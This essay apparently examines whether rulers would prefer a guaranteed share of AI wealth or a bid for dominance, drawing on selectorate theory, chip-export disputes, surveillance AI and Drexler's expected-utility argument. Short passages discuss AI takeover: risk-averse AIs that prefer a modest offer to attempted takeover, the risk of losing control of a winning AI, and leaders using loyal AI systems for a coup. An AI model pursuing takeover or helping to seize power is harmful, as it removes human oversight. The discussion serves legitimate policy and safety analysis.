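# Private spoils of AI dominance and shared AI abundance: what ruling coalitions stand to gain

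## The choice between a guaranteed share and a bid for dominance

Advanced AI may produce a great deal of new wealth, and the countries closest to building it can pursue that wealth in two broad ways. They can agree with their rivals that each country will get a *guaranteed share*, meaning some of the wealth no matter who ends up with the best systems. Or one country can make a *bid for dominance*, trying to get so far ahead that the others never catch up and then deciding for itself what to pass on. The bidder might win nearly everything, but it might also lose to a rival or start a war that leaves everyone poorer.

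With most technologies, a bid for dominance would hardly be worth the risk, because a leader's advantage fades as others copy it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a survey of problems that very fast AI progress could bring, suggests that AI may be different. A country or company at the frontier could turn a temporary lead into a permanent one by seizing sources of power that nobody has exploited yet. In the extreme case, almost all power would end up with one country, company or even person.

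The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have so far discussed much narrower matters than how to divide the wealth from AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold talks on the "risks and benefits" of AI and to open a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Trump has also said that beating China is the main thing in the AI race. In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The same article says Trump was reluctant to add new guardrails, explaining that he wanted to preserve American leadership. Neither report describes any plan to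 share the proceeds, so a guaranteed share is still a hypothetical offer, and it is unclear who would accept it.

### Who makes the choice

A country's rulers decide whether to accept an offer, and they have to think about staying in office as well as about the country's welfare. Shorthand like "China wants" or "America would never accept" is harmless for many purposes, but here it hides the difference between the rulers' interests and the country's.

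Suppose a settlement would double the income of every household in a country. That would be a wonderful deal for the average citizen, but the ruler will want to know whether it would leave both the ruler and the allies who could remove the ruler better off than the alternative. It could easily do so, since the allies' household incomes would double too. But it might not if the allies already live well and the alternative would give each of them an industry.

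The risks can also fall unevenly. If a ruler would receive a tenth of the winnings from a conflict but owns only a hundredth of what the country stakes on it, the conflict is a much better bet for the ruler than for the country. Economists who study war call the ratio of these two shares the ruler's *political bias*, which is ten in this hypothetical case. A ruler with a bias of one would have the same incentive to gamble as the country as a whole.

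*Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow, Siverson and Smith, 2002) gives the standard terms for describing whose support a ruler needs. The *selectorate* is everyone who has a say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in power, and its size is the smallest number of supporters that would be enough. The leader falls if too many members of the coalition defect to a challenger who can form a winning coalition of his own.

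*Political Competition and Economic Growth* (2001), an earlier article by the same four, illustrates the difference with the United States and Saddam Hussein's Iraq. In the United States, the selectorate is everyone with the right to vote. Bill Clinton's winning coalition in 1992 was the 43 percent or so who voted for him, or perhaps only as many of them as he needed to get past George Bush's 38 percent. Either way, it included tens of millions of people, too many for a president to reward personally. Every adult in Iraq could vote too, so on paper the selectorate was just as broad. But the Republican Guard and Hussein's kinsmen from the Tikrit area kept him in power, and they were few enough for him to reward one by one.

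A small coalition is not quite the same thing as a dictatorship. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues point to India, where elections were free and competitive but a local patron could often deliver a whole bloc of votes. A prime minister there could win by satisfying the patrons, who were far fewer than the voters. So when the question is how a ruler would respond to an offer, the number of supporters the ruler really depends on is a better guide than the label on the regime. (It is also much harder to measure, as the four authors admit.)

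A ruler rarely has to spend all of the state's revenue to keep the coalition loyal. The remainder is the ruler's *discretionary surplus*. *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (2024), a reworking of the theory, treats it as money the leader hoards and spends on a whim. The leader might spend it on a palace or a hospital. Either way, the surplus gives the ruler a personal stake in the outcome, separate from the coalition's.

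### Goods that a ruler can withhold

Whether an AI gain is useful for rewarding supporters depends on what kind of good it is. Economists classify goods by two separate criteria.

A good is *excludable* if someone can keep others from using it. A landowner can turn trespassers away, but someone who pays for a streetlight can't stop the neighbours from seeing by it. A good is *rival* if one person's use leaves less for others. If Bob eats a grain of rice, Sally can't, whereas Bob's enjoyment of a Bruckner symphony takes nothing from hers. These examples come from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods*, and they show that a good can have one property without the other. An AI model behind a login page is fully excludable, because the operator can close any account, but it is only mildly rival. One more user doesn't wear the model out, though each request occupies chips that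 somebody else may have wanted.

| Term | Meaning | Everyday example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excludable benefit | The provider can withhold it from people it chooses to leave out | Land | A model that answers only approved accounts |
| Public good | It reaches everyone in a country, and nobody can withhold it from individuals | National defence | The end of an epidemic, thanks to a vaccine that AI helped to design |
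| Private good | Chosen people get it and the rest do not | A flat | A data-centre contract for a supporter's firm |
| Club good | A group shares it and keeps outsiders out | A film in a cinema | A powerful model open only to the security services |
| Rent | Income above what competition would allow, from control of something scarce or protected | Extra profit from holding a scarce import licence | Extra profit for the only firm with permission to sell advanced AI |

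Economics and political science use "private good" slightly differently. For economists, a private good is both excludable and rival, like food. For Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, it only has to be something the leader can award to particular people, such as a state monopoly, a bribe, or access to special shops when ordinary ones are empty. By their definition, a secret AI model that serves the ruler's inner circle would be a private good, although an economist would call it a club good.

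The looser usage makes sense for politics because a reward secures loyalty only if the ruler can take it away. A general who joins a plot would lose the contract, but he would still benefit from clean air and the end of the epidemic, so those benefits give him no reason to stay out of the plot. Rivalry limits how many supporters a ruler can reward. When more supporters share a fixed sum of money, each gets less, but a ruler could give a thousand supporters access to a powerful model almost as easily as ten, at least until so many people have it that it stops being an advantage.

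Discussions of AI competition tend to conflate two kinds of exclusion: keeping benefits from other countries, and keeping them from citizens outside the ruling coalition. National defence protects all citizens but no foreigners, while slower global warming benefits people everywhere. Dominance benefits a country to the extent that the dominant country can keep the gains from others, because there is little reason to fight for a benefit that would have arrived anyway. A small coalition gains more from dominance than other citizens do only if the benefits can also be kept from those citizens.

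Whether people can be excluded from a good can depend on technology and law. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that radio broadcasts used to be a public good, since anyone with a receiver could tune in, until digital technology made it easy to shut listeners out. Similarly, anyone can use a scientific idea unless somebody patents it. Rulers sometimes deliberately choose policies whose benefits they can restrict. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues cite Robert Bates's work on African governments that forced farmers to sell their crops to a state board below the world price, then returned some of the loss as cheap loans, seed and fertilizer. A better price would have helped every farmer, while the subsidies went to the farmers the government picked.

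Most policies bring both public and private benefits. An army protects everyone, but the contracts to equip it also enrich a few people, especially if the government gives the work to its cronies instead of taking open bids. A national AI programme would presumably be similar, so it is more useful to ask how much of a given gain a ruler can divert than whether the gain is public or private.

A ruler can most easily hand over a whole stream of income in the form of rents, which economists define as payments above the minimum the recipient would accept. In Econlib's online encyclopedia of economics, David Henderson gives the example of someone who earns $150,000 but would stay in the job for $130,000, and so collects $20,000 of rent. Governments can create rents on a far larger scale by deciding who may do business. Henderson reports the economist Anne Krueger's estimate that import licences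 alone generated rents worth about 15 percent of Turkey's gross national product in 1968. The licences were valuable because the state issued so few of them. Rents could become an even larger part of the economy if AI takes over much of the work that people now do for wages. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* suggests that most income would then come from owning capital and land, unless governments redistributed it.

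### Why a sure share might be enough

An extra thousand dollars matters much more to a family that struggles to heat its home than to a billionaire. Economists call this *diminishing marginal utility*, meaning that each further unit of wealth adds less well-being than the one before. This is a reason to prefer sure things to gambles. Someone who can have half of an enormous fortune for certain would be unwise to stake it on a coin toss for the whole, because the second half would add much less to their life than the first. They might well settle for much less than half. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* proposes that companies train AI systems to value resources in this way, so that they would prefer a fairly small offer to a risky attempt at takeover.

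Rulers are a harder case, partly because nobody can train them. The reasoning also covers only what the decision-maker receives. If a ruler and a few allies would receive little of a huge national share, we can't infer much from its size about whether they would accept it.

### Two open questions and four views

A ruler's choice between a guaranteed share and a bid for dominance depends on which gains from AI the ruler can capture privately, and on whether dependence on a small coalition makes the guaranteed share the less attractive option.

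The first question matters because if nearly all of AI's benefits reach every citizen, winning the race gives a ruler's circle little that is exclusively theirs. But answering it would not answer the second, because a settlement might also give the ruler money to hand out to friends, and those friends might have their own reasons to worry about a ruler who wins too completely.

Little published work addresses this exact problem. Research on how rulers reward their supporters mostly predates modern AI, and the best-known argument for sharing AI wealth describes "actors" who divide resources, without coalitions inside them. This section therefore draws the case on each side from political economy and recent research on AI and power, and some steps are inferences that nobody has tested directly. Four views emerge.

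- **Abundance makes a guaranteed share enough, even for rulers.** Drexler (2018), in *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, argues that once resources grow a thousandfold, taking everything is worth little more than taking a reasonable share, and far riskier.
- **Small coalitions prefer spoils they can keep.** If rulers with few supporters survive by handing out private goods, as the selectorate model implies, then a share that enriches the whole country may appeal to them less than a prize they can reserve for their friends.
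- **AI frees rulers from needing citizens.** Even dictators now rely on people to run the state and put down uprisings, and loyal automated armies and bureaucracies could take over that work, which would leave a ruler with less reason to share anything.
- **A settlement can pay the ruler as well as the country.** Nothing forces negotiators to offer only benefits that reach everyone, so the terms could include enough for the ruler and the inner circle to make the sure thing worth taking.

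## Which gains from AI leadership a ruler can keep private

A lead in AI would bring a ruler many gains, some much easier than others to reserve for friends. How easy depends on what keeps other people out, which may be a law, a contract, a password or secrecy. Each of these barriers can fail, so a private gain may not stay private.

### Permissions and contracts

The leading country controls scarce things that others badly want, such as advanced chips, sites with enough electricity for a data centre, and large government contracts. If officials decide case by case who gets them, the winners collect rents. Competing firms and foreign buyers lose directly, while citizens lose less visibly through higher prices or lost state revenue. An auction would move most of the rent to the treasury, and granting permission to every applicant would eliminate it.

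American chip export policy shows how much can depend on official discretion. A Biden administration rule let some countries buy unlimited chips, capped purchases by others, and barred the rest from buying any. The United Arab Emirates was in the capped group. According to *American National Security for Sale*, a report by the opposition Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee, the Commerce Department rescinded the rule on 13 May 2025. The next day the United States announced a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati AI company G42. A published cap leaves officials little room to grant favors, but without it the UAE's supply depended on what the administration was willing to approve.

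Those approvals have drawn scrutiny because of an earlier payment. Four days before Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, two lieutenants of Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan signed a contract to invest $500 million in World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company that the Trump family helped found. Tahnoon is the UAE's national security adviser and chairs G42, where both lieutenants hold senior posts. In return, a company tied to Tahnoon received 49 percent of World Liberty. The Wall Street Journal broke the story a year later, and Weiss (2026) reported in *How a ‘spy sheikh’ bought 49% of the Trump family’s flagship crypto* that a World Liberty spokesperson had confirmed the transaction.

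It is also on the record that the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips in November 2025. The evidence for where the $500 million went comes from press reports. The Senate Democrats cite the Journal for at least $187 million paid up front to Trump family entities and at least $31 million to the family of Steve Witkoff, Trump's Middle East envoy and a co-founder of the company. Semafor's *UAE royal took stake in Trump family firm, WSJ reports* (2026) also mentions a payout to the Witkoffs and describes the deal as secret.

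Whether the money influenced the chip decisions is disputed. The Senate Banking Democrats list ten policy actions that benefited the UAE after the investment and argue that these raise the possibility of a "pay to play" scheme. World Liberty's spokesperson told Weiss that any link to the administration's chip decisions was "100% false", and the White House said there were no conflicts of interest. Bloomberg Law's *Trump Denies Knowledge of $500 Million Abu Dhabi Crypto Stake* (2026) quotes Trump as saying "I don't know about it" and reports that he said his sons were handling the business. In November he confirmed that he co-owns World Liberty but said he knew nothing about its UAE-linked investors, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Confirms He Co-Owns Crypto Firm but Says 'I Know Nothing'* (2026). When a Democratic lawmaker questioned the timing again later that month, the company and the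 White House repeated their denials, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Family's $500 Million Crypto Deal Faces Fresh Questions Over UAE Royal-Backed* (2026).

The dates alone don't show whether the payment led to the chip sales. Tahnoon had already asked the Biden White House for advanced chips, and an administration keen on Gulf investment might have approved the sales anyway. But even if the denials are true, the case shows how private a gain connected with AI policy can be. A foreign buyer of American chips paid half a billion dollars into a company that a president's family partly owned. Congress did not have to appropriate the money, and it never passed through the treasury.

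### Gains to a person and gains to a treasury

Trump also has a more ordinary financial interest in AI. Disclosure documents show that he held tens of millions of dollars' worth of shares in the chipmaker Nvidia (Vincent, 2026, *Trump owned millions in Nvidia stock as he pressed chip giant*). In November 2026 he pressed the company to reinstate its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had stepped down after revelations about his personal life. CNBC has counted 103 Nvidia trades by the president's accounts, worth up to $97.5 million. The Trump Organization replied that the arrangements for those trades were meant to "avoid even the appearance of a conflict of interest" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s accounts made 103 Nvidia trades worth up to $97.5M*). The White House also denies a conflict of interest over Nvidia, the Danish newspaper B.T. reported (Madsen, 2026, *Vækker stor kritik*).

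The dispute is partly about what kind of trust holds the president's assets. The White House says that his children manage the trust. *Trump's AI-related Investments Pose Possible Conflicts* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Washington Post, which points out that, unlike his recent predecessors, he has not used a blind trust and has continued to buy and sell stocks in office. Both statements can be true, because in a blind trust the owner does not know what the trustee has bought, and that is hard to ensure when the trustee is his son.

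Listed shares are nevertheless a poor way to keep a gain private. Landers (2026), in *How Trump may have profited from Huang's return to Nvidia*, puts the president's possible gain in the millions. Tangermann (2026), in *Trump’s Deep Financial Ties to Nvidia Should Be a National Scandal*, cites the Guardian's estimate that he may have gained up to $15 million in a week when Nvidia regained almost $1 trillion in market value. On those figures, Trump received at most about $15 of every $1 million of the increase, and the rest went to Nvidia's other shareholders, including many people who would never vote for him. Fifteen million dollars could still sway a person's judgement, though the New York Times describes the Nvidia stake as only a fraction of his holdings.

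Private companies can choose their investors, so they suit a ruler's family better. *Trump Family's Ties to Nvidia Draw Questions and Criticism* (Political Wire, 2026) quotes the Times as reporting that the president's sons are officers at firms that have invested alongside Nvidia in several technology companies. An ordinary saver can't simply buy into such deals. World Liberty was even more exclusive. If the reported figures are right, more than a third of the $500 million went directly to the Trump family's entities.

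The US government has meanwhile become a large investor. By December 2026 it held stakes in 41 companies, an unprecedented number, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. The Wall Street Journal counts 43 deals involving more than 40 companies, and the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, estimates that about $30 billion is involved. 金融界's *特朗普政府持股版图横跨40多家公司，投入约300亿美元！* (2026) relays both figures and reports that the government acquired its best-known stake, 9.9 percent of the chipmaker Intel, in August 2025 for about $8.9 billion. That stake was worth $61 billion at its peak, then fell to around $41 billion in a sell-off.

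The US government's paper gain of some $32 billion on its Intel shares is far more than any estimate of what Trump made on Nvidia, but he can't sell the shares and keep the money. In selectorate terms, the gain becomes private only if a leader later steers the proceeds to supporters or has enough control of the budget to treat them as discretionary surplus. How easily a leader could do that depends on the country's legislature and courts.

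### Control of firms

State ownership of a company brings shareholder votes as well as dividends, and the votes are easier for a ruler to keep private. Dividends go into a budget that many people can fight over, while whoever has the final say in government decides who should run the company or where it should build a factory. This control is rival as well as excludable, because two people who want different chief executives can't both get their way.

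A government can even have some control over a company without a conventional economic interest in it. The *golden share* in US Steel, for example, gives the federal government only vetoes over certain business decisions, according to the methodology of the Cato Institute's *Government Ownership Dashboard*. A bare count of the stakes in the dashboard can mislead, because it includes warrants and options (rights to acquire shares later) that the government has not exercised. It also leaves out investments that a federal development agency makes under a power Congress expressly gave it in 2018.

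Intel's experience shows how a government can acquire influence over a company. *USA Inc. could become Nvidia's next big shareholder* (Primack, 2026) describes materials prepared for Intel's board and unsealed in a shareholder lawsuit. According to these materials, a Commerce Department lawyer told Intel's chief financial officer not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation". They also record advice that refusing would have consequences and that the board should weigh the benefits of a friend in the administration, including help with customers. The materials are Intel's account of what officials said, and the full notes of the meeting remain sealed at Intel's request.

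The administration had leverage because Intel was due grants under the CHIPS Act, a subsidy programme for American semiconductor production. The programme's designers had not intended companies to give up equity in return for the grants. If the board materials are accurate, officials used a subsidy with a public purpose to gain a say in the firm. The offer of help with customers also resembles a private good.

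Trump joined an Nvidia board meeting, pressed for Huang's return and got it, without needing a government stake in the company. Primack expects any new directors to be even more loyal to Huang and, through him, to the president. But members of both parties in Congress are unhappy with Huang and the White House, and lawmakers have been questioning Huang about chip smuggling. Trump has also talked about buying a stake in Nvidia, and senior officials told the news site Semafor that people should take the idea seriously.

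A law could make this kind of control less private by requiring the state's shares to be non-voting, or by putting them in a fund whose managers the president can't dismiss. Courts can also limit it by enforcing directors' duties to the other shareholders, as those at Intel are asking them to do. Such rules matter for proposals to give the public a stake in AI firms, because a fund that pays every citizen a dividend might still let one person control the votes.

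### Security services and surveillance

Security is partly a public good. If AI helps the police stop a train bombing, the passengers benefit whether or not they support the government. But a ruler can keep control over who is watched, because only people with access to the surveillance system can search it, and secrecy keeps out citizens, courts and sometimes even other agencies. The ruler can use the system against a protest leader, or against a minister who has started meeting people the ruler distrusts.

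*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao, Yang and colleagues, 2023) examines how Chinese officials used an earlier generation of AI. It compares 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local authorities bought more facial-recognition AI and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after an episode of unrest.

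Showing that the purchases worked is harder, because officials buy cameras where they already expect trouble. The economists therefore used the weather, which police cannot control and which can make people more likely to protest. In places that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, weather that favors protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. This is good but indirect evidence that the technology deterred protest. The count also relies on news reports, so if officials in those places were also better at suppressing news of protests, some of the decline might be in reporting rather than in protests.

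The contracts also helped the suppliers. In the two years after winning one, a firm produced about 49 percent more software products than it had before, and the new software included commercial products as well as tools for the state. Officials got fewer protests and the chosen firms got income and experience, but the benefits weren't all private, because ordinary customers also got more software.

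Later work by the same economists suggests that rulers elsewhere want this private good and can import it. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) finds that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy facial-recognition AI from China, and more so in years of domestic unrest. Their purchases of AI from the United States don't show the same pattern. These are correlations, and a government facing unrest might be increasing repression in several ways at once. Still, they mean that a ruler may not need to lead in AI to get useful surveillance tools. A lead would matter more if newer systems were much better at surveillance and the leading country refused to sell them.

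Independent courts could make the advantage less private by requiring warrants, and so could a legislature with access to the search logs. The police could still use AI, but a ruler would find it harder to use their systems for personal ends.

### Personal command of the most capable systems

A ruler might also want direct use of the best AI systems for advice, planning, cyber operations or supervising the rest of the state. In principle, this access is very easy to withhold, because a model can run in one secure building with only a handful of accounts, and the ruler could exclude the cabinet as easily as the public. But someone else usually owns the building, and the developer, which trains the model and either runs it or supplies it under contract, may refuse some uses.

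The Pentagon has tried to remove that obstacle in its dispute with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government would not accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that the company asked for a rehearing in October.

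The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes both decisions in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

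The dispute shows that a developer's conditions can limit what a government does with a model, and that a government may punish a developer for insisting on them. It is weak evidence of a president seeking personal command of AI. Any army would worry about a supplier that could change how its equipment behaves in the middle of a war. The Pentagon is also a huge institution that answers to Congress and the courts, and judges have reviewed its decisions in this case. But if a state won unrestricted use for good military reasons, a later leader would inherit it.

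How far a ruler could keep such command private would depend on which checks remained. Requiring several officials to approve sensitive uses would spread control beyond the ruler, as would keeping records that a legislature could inspect. Competition between developers could help the ruler keep control, because a government refused by one developer can try another. In the extreme case, a leader could use loyal AI systems to seize power in a coup. This leaves open whether the ruler's own allies, in China or elsewhere, would want their leader to have this much power over them.

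### Growth, medicine, knowledge and cheap services

The benefits that people usually have in mind when they talk about AI abundance are harder to confine, though not equally so.

| Gain | How it spreads | How a ruler could withhold it | What makes that difficult |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Higher wages, lower prices, more tax revenue | Reserve ownership and public spending for supporters | Competition, and reliance on broad popular support |
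| Medical advances | Published methods, fewer infections | Ration the treatment | Cheap copies, and diseases that spread between people |
| Scientific knowledge | Publication, teaching, imitation | Keep results secret or enforce patents | Rediscovery by others, and the expiry of patents |
| Cheap AI services | Competition between providers | Close accounts or refuse permission to open them | Models that people can download and run themselves |

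Growth is a total, so the useful question is whether a ruler can withhold the income that makes it up. When growth raises the demand for workers, employers have to share some of that income as wages, even if the ruler would rather they didn't. If AI replaced most paid work, less income would reach citizens as wages, and most of them might gain only what the government or the owners of the machines chose to pass on.

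Medicine mixes public and private benefits differently. Once researchers have published how a drug works, a ruler can't easily keep the knowledge in one country, let alone one social class. But pills and hospital beds are private goods. A ruler could quite easily reserve a treatment that slows ageing for the elite if it required rare equipment, but would find this much harder if any competent chemist could make it. Even a selfish ruler has a reason to treat outsiders for infectious diseases, because they might infect the ruler or the elite.

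Knowledge tends to spread, but the owner of an AI system can delay this by not publishing what the system discovers. A mathematical proof would benefit a ruler's friends little more than everyone else, but a new way to break into computers is valuable largely because others don't know it. A government that discovered one would therefore have a strong reason to keep it secret.

Cheap AI services are the easiest of the four to mistake for a public good. Suppose a government promises every citizen medical, legal and tutoring help through a free account on a national AI system. Everyone has access, but the state can cancel any account. Officials could cut off a journalist, or offer loyal households a better model than their neighbours get.

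Wide access to AI is a policy that a ruler can reverse. The ruler would lose something by doing so, especially if the government taxes the work people do with AI, but would lose much less by cutting off one dissident than by cutting off a province. Citizens would be safer if they could choose between many providers, or had a legal right to service that a court would enforce. They would be safer still if they could run a good model on their own computers, because they wouldn't depend on an account that a provider can close, and a file that millions of people have copied is hard to take back.

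### How long the rents last

A supporter deciding whether to back a dangerous bid for dominance has more to gain the longer the resulting monopoly would last. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models when a lead in AI would last. The AI in the model is artificial general intelligence, which can do any work that people do.

The model tracks the gaps between two competing economies in the quality of their technology, how widely they use it, how much hardware they have and, in some versions, capital. A lead can grow because better AI gets wider use, wider use provides experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more chips. Imitation narrows the lead, since the follower can copy the leader's methods without repeating all the work. Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with different assumptions about the strength of these forces.

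In the simulations, the follower caught up when imitation and similar forces were strong enough, but even a modest lead grew into extreme dominance when the feedback passed certain thresholds. Learning from use and reinvesting profits were sometimes enough to cause this, even without AI that rapidly improves itself. The follower had a much better chance of changing the result if it acted while the gap was small. Sytsma treats lasting dominance as a real possibility but not inevitable, and the model leaves out problems such as misuse and loss of control. It covers whole economies, so it doesn't show whether the winning country's rents would go to its citizens or to the ruler's friends.

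Current prices suggest that rents from any particular model will be short-lived. The research group Epoch AI (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and less than $6,000 in two. Some costs have fallen faster. Answering PhD-level science questions with 75 percent accuracy cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop. A ruler who gave a friend the exclusive right to sell that service would have given away very little, unless the state also kept cheaper rivals out of the market.

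Copies also arrive quickly. Developers of *open-weight* models release the numerical parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka calculates that in early December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public, and the best American one was about six months behind. His comparison uses benchmark scores and covers only public models, so a developer or government with a better unreleased model would have a longer lead.

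These figures challenge the RAND model less than they may seem to, because they measure the gap in technology, which could stay small while the gaps in hardware and use grew. If two countries have equally good models but one has ten times as many chips, it can run ten times as many copies. Cheap models might make chips and electricity more valuable, because people would find more uses for the models. The most lasting rents would then come from owning data centres and power stations, or from deciding who may build them.

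A three-month lead can also be valuable if the leader keeps renewing it. Within months, rivals may also have a model that can find flaws in today's software, but by then the leader will have used its own and may have a better one. Such a lead matters more in a conflict, where each side needs to stay ahead of the other, than in medicine, where a cure works just as well after everyone else has it. For a ruler's friends, though, the lead is an uncertain source of wealth, because they would need access to each new model and the ruler could cut them off at any upgrade.

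Rents created by law do not fade in the same way, because an export permit or an exclusive licence stays valuable for as long as the state restricts the supply and enforces the restriction. A ruler could make AI rents last longer by banning open-weight models or limiting who may own large numbers of chips. There may be good safety reasons for such rules, which would make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a government was protecting the public or its friends' profits.

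## The view that abundance makes a guaranteed share enough, even for rulers

Even a ruler who could protect AI rents for decades might decide they weren't worth a war. Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2018 talk that AI could produce so much wealth that rivals would have little reason to fight over their shares. He developed the argument in a 2024 essay with the same title. He calls such outcomes "paretotopian", meaning that almost everyone would be much better off than today and almost nobody worse off.

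### From a fixed stock to a thousandfold expansion

Drexler begins with two parties dividing a fixed stock of resources. Whatever one gains, the other loses, so their interests are directly opposed. This remains true under diminishing marginal utility, although a loss may then hurt one party more than the matching gain benefits the other.

If the total grows by half, both parties can gain, but taking most of it is still tempting and still does the other party a lot of harm. Suppose each party starts with 50 units and the total rises from 100 to 150. A party that takes 90 percent of the new total gets 135 and leaves its rival with 15, down from 50, so the rival would have good reason to resist.

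If two parties hold 50 units each and the total grows a thousandfold, there are 100,000 units to divide. A party that takes 90 percent gets 90,000 units instead of the 50,000 it would get from an equal split, and its rival gets 10,000, which is 200 times what the rival started with. Drexler argues that the difference between 50,000 and 90,000 looks small to someone who has only 50 today.

Trying to get more is also dangerous. A party that reaches for nearly everything will provoke opposition that a fairer proposal would not, and the resulting conflict could destroy much of what both sides hoped to gain. Drexler concludes that, given this risk, trying to grab everything has a negative expected value. The best strategy is to aim for a division that the other parties will see as reasonably fair.

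He gives two more reasons for thinking that abundance would make conflict less attractive. Some wants can be satisfied, so a person who has enough gains little from more. And one country can use many of the goods that AI would make plentiful, such as drug designs and software, without leaving less for others, so countries have no need to fight over them.

In a later essay, *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Drexler argues that nobody can be confident of winning anyway. A rival may have made discoveries in secret, or may have broken into systems that their owners think are safe. Chinese hackers spent years inside critical American infrastructure before they were discovered in 2023. A visible lead might be even more dangerous, because a nuclear power that believed it was losing might set off a weapon at high altitude, destroying unprotected electronics, including data centres,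 for hundreds of kilometres around.

### How sure of winning a ruler would have to be

A simple calculation shows how much this argument depends on abundance. It assumes a single ruler who receives a fixed proportion of the country's resources, so it leaves out how the ruler would divide the spoils among supporters. Two rivals each start with half of all resources, and AI will multiply the total by G. A settlement would preserve the equal split. A successful bid for dominance would give the ruler's side 90 percent of the new total, and a failed one would leave it with only what it has today.

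Drexler uses logarithmic utility, in which every doubling of resources adds the same amount of well-being. If resources are measured as multiples of what the ruler has now, the settlement is worth ln(G) and failure is worth ln(1), which is zero. Victory is worth ln(1.8 × G), because a 90 percent share is 1.8 times a half share. If p is the probability of winning, the ruler should gamble only if p × ln(1.8 × G) is greater than ln(G), which means p must exceed ln(G) / ln(1.8 × G).

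If resources grow 1.5-fold, the threshold is 0.405 / 0.993, or about 0.41. If they grow 1000-fold, it is 6.91 / 7.50, or about 0.92. A ruler who thinks the chance of winning the race is 50% should therefore gamble in the first case and accept the guaranteed share in the second.

In both cases, moving from an equal share to 90 percent adds 0.59 units of well-being. But a ruler who fails gives up 0.41 units when resources grow by half and 6.91 when they grow a thousandfold. So in this model, abundance makes the ruler more cautious because there is much more to lose, not because victory is less attractive.

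The threshold would be higher still if failure left the ruler worse off than today. Drexler illustrates the choice in a later essay, *Coercive Cooperation*, with payoffs of 95 for mutual cooperation, 100 for winning and −100 for losing. With these payoffs, a ruler would need a more than 97.5 percent chance of winning to prefer the gamble.

To enjoy the prize, a ruler also needs the winning AI to stay under control. *AI as a Trojan horse race* (Grace, 2026) compares AI developers to cities, each hurrying to drag a wooden horse through its gates before its enemies bring in theirs. Nobody knows whether the horses contain treasure or enemy soldiers. If a ruler had a 95 percent chance of beating the rival, and then a 95 percent chance that the winning AI would stay under control, the chance of enjoying the prize would be about 90 percent, which is slightly too low in the thousandfold case.

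### When the size of the expansion drops out

These thresholds depend heavily on the assumption that a failed bid forfeits the whole expansion. If the winner instead takes 90 percent of the enlarged total and leaves the loser 10 percent, failure is worth ln(0.2 × G) and the threshold becomes ln(5) / ln(9), or about 0.73. This threshold does not depend on G, because growth multiplies all three outcomes by the same factor and so adds the same amount to the utility of each.

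| Growth in total resources | Chance of winning needed if failure leaves the ruler at the starting level | Chance needed if the loser gets 10 percent of the new total |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| 10-fold | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| 1000-fold | 0.92 | 0.73 |

The result holds for every utility function with *constant relative risk aversion*, not just logarithmic ones. Constant relative risk aversion means a person's willingness to bet a given percentage of their wealth doesn't depend on how wealthy they are. Logarithmic utility has a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 1. A ruler with a coefficient of 2 would need a 90 percent chance of winning, and one who didn't mind risk at all would need only 50 percent. Both figures would be the same if the expansion were a million-fold.

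This is awkward for Drexler. A thousandfold expansion is reassuring partly because even a greedy winner could leave everyone else far richer than today, but rulers who expect the winner to do so have less to fear from losing. In the thousandfold case, a loser's share of 10 percent lowers the threshold from 0.92 to 0.73.

Abundance itself therefore discourages the gamble only if there is a real risk of losing the expansion or if the ruler's wants can be fully satisfied. The risk seems real. A war could destroy the factories and data centres that the expansion depends on. If half of all failed bids ended that way and the other half left the loser with 10 percent, the threshold in the thousandfold case would be about 0.88. A ruler might also lose office after a defeat, and would then be unable to enjoy the country's 10 percent.

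### One large decision or many small ones

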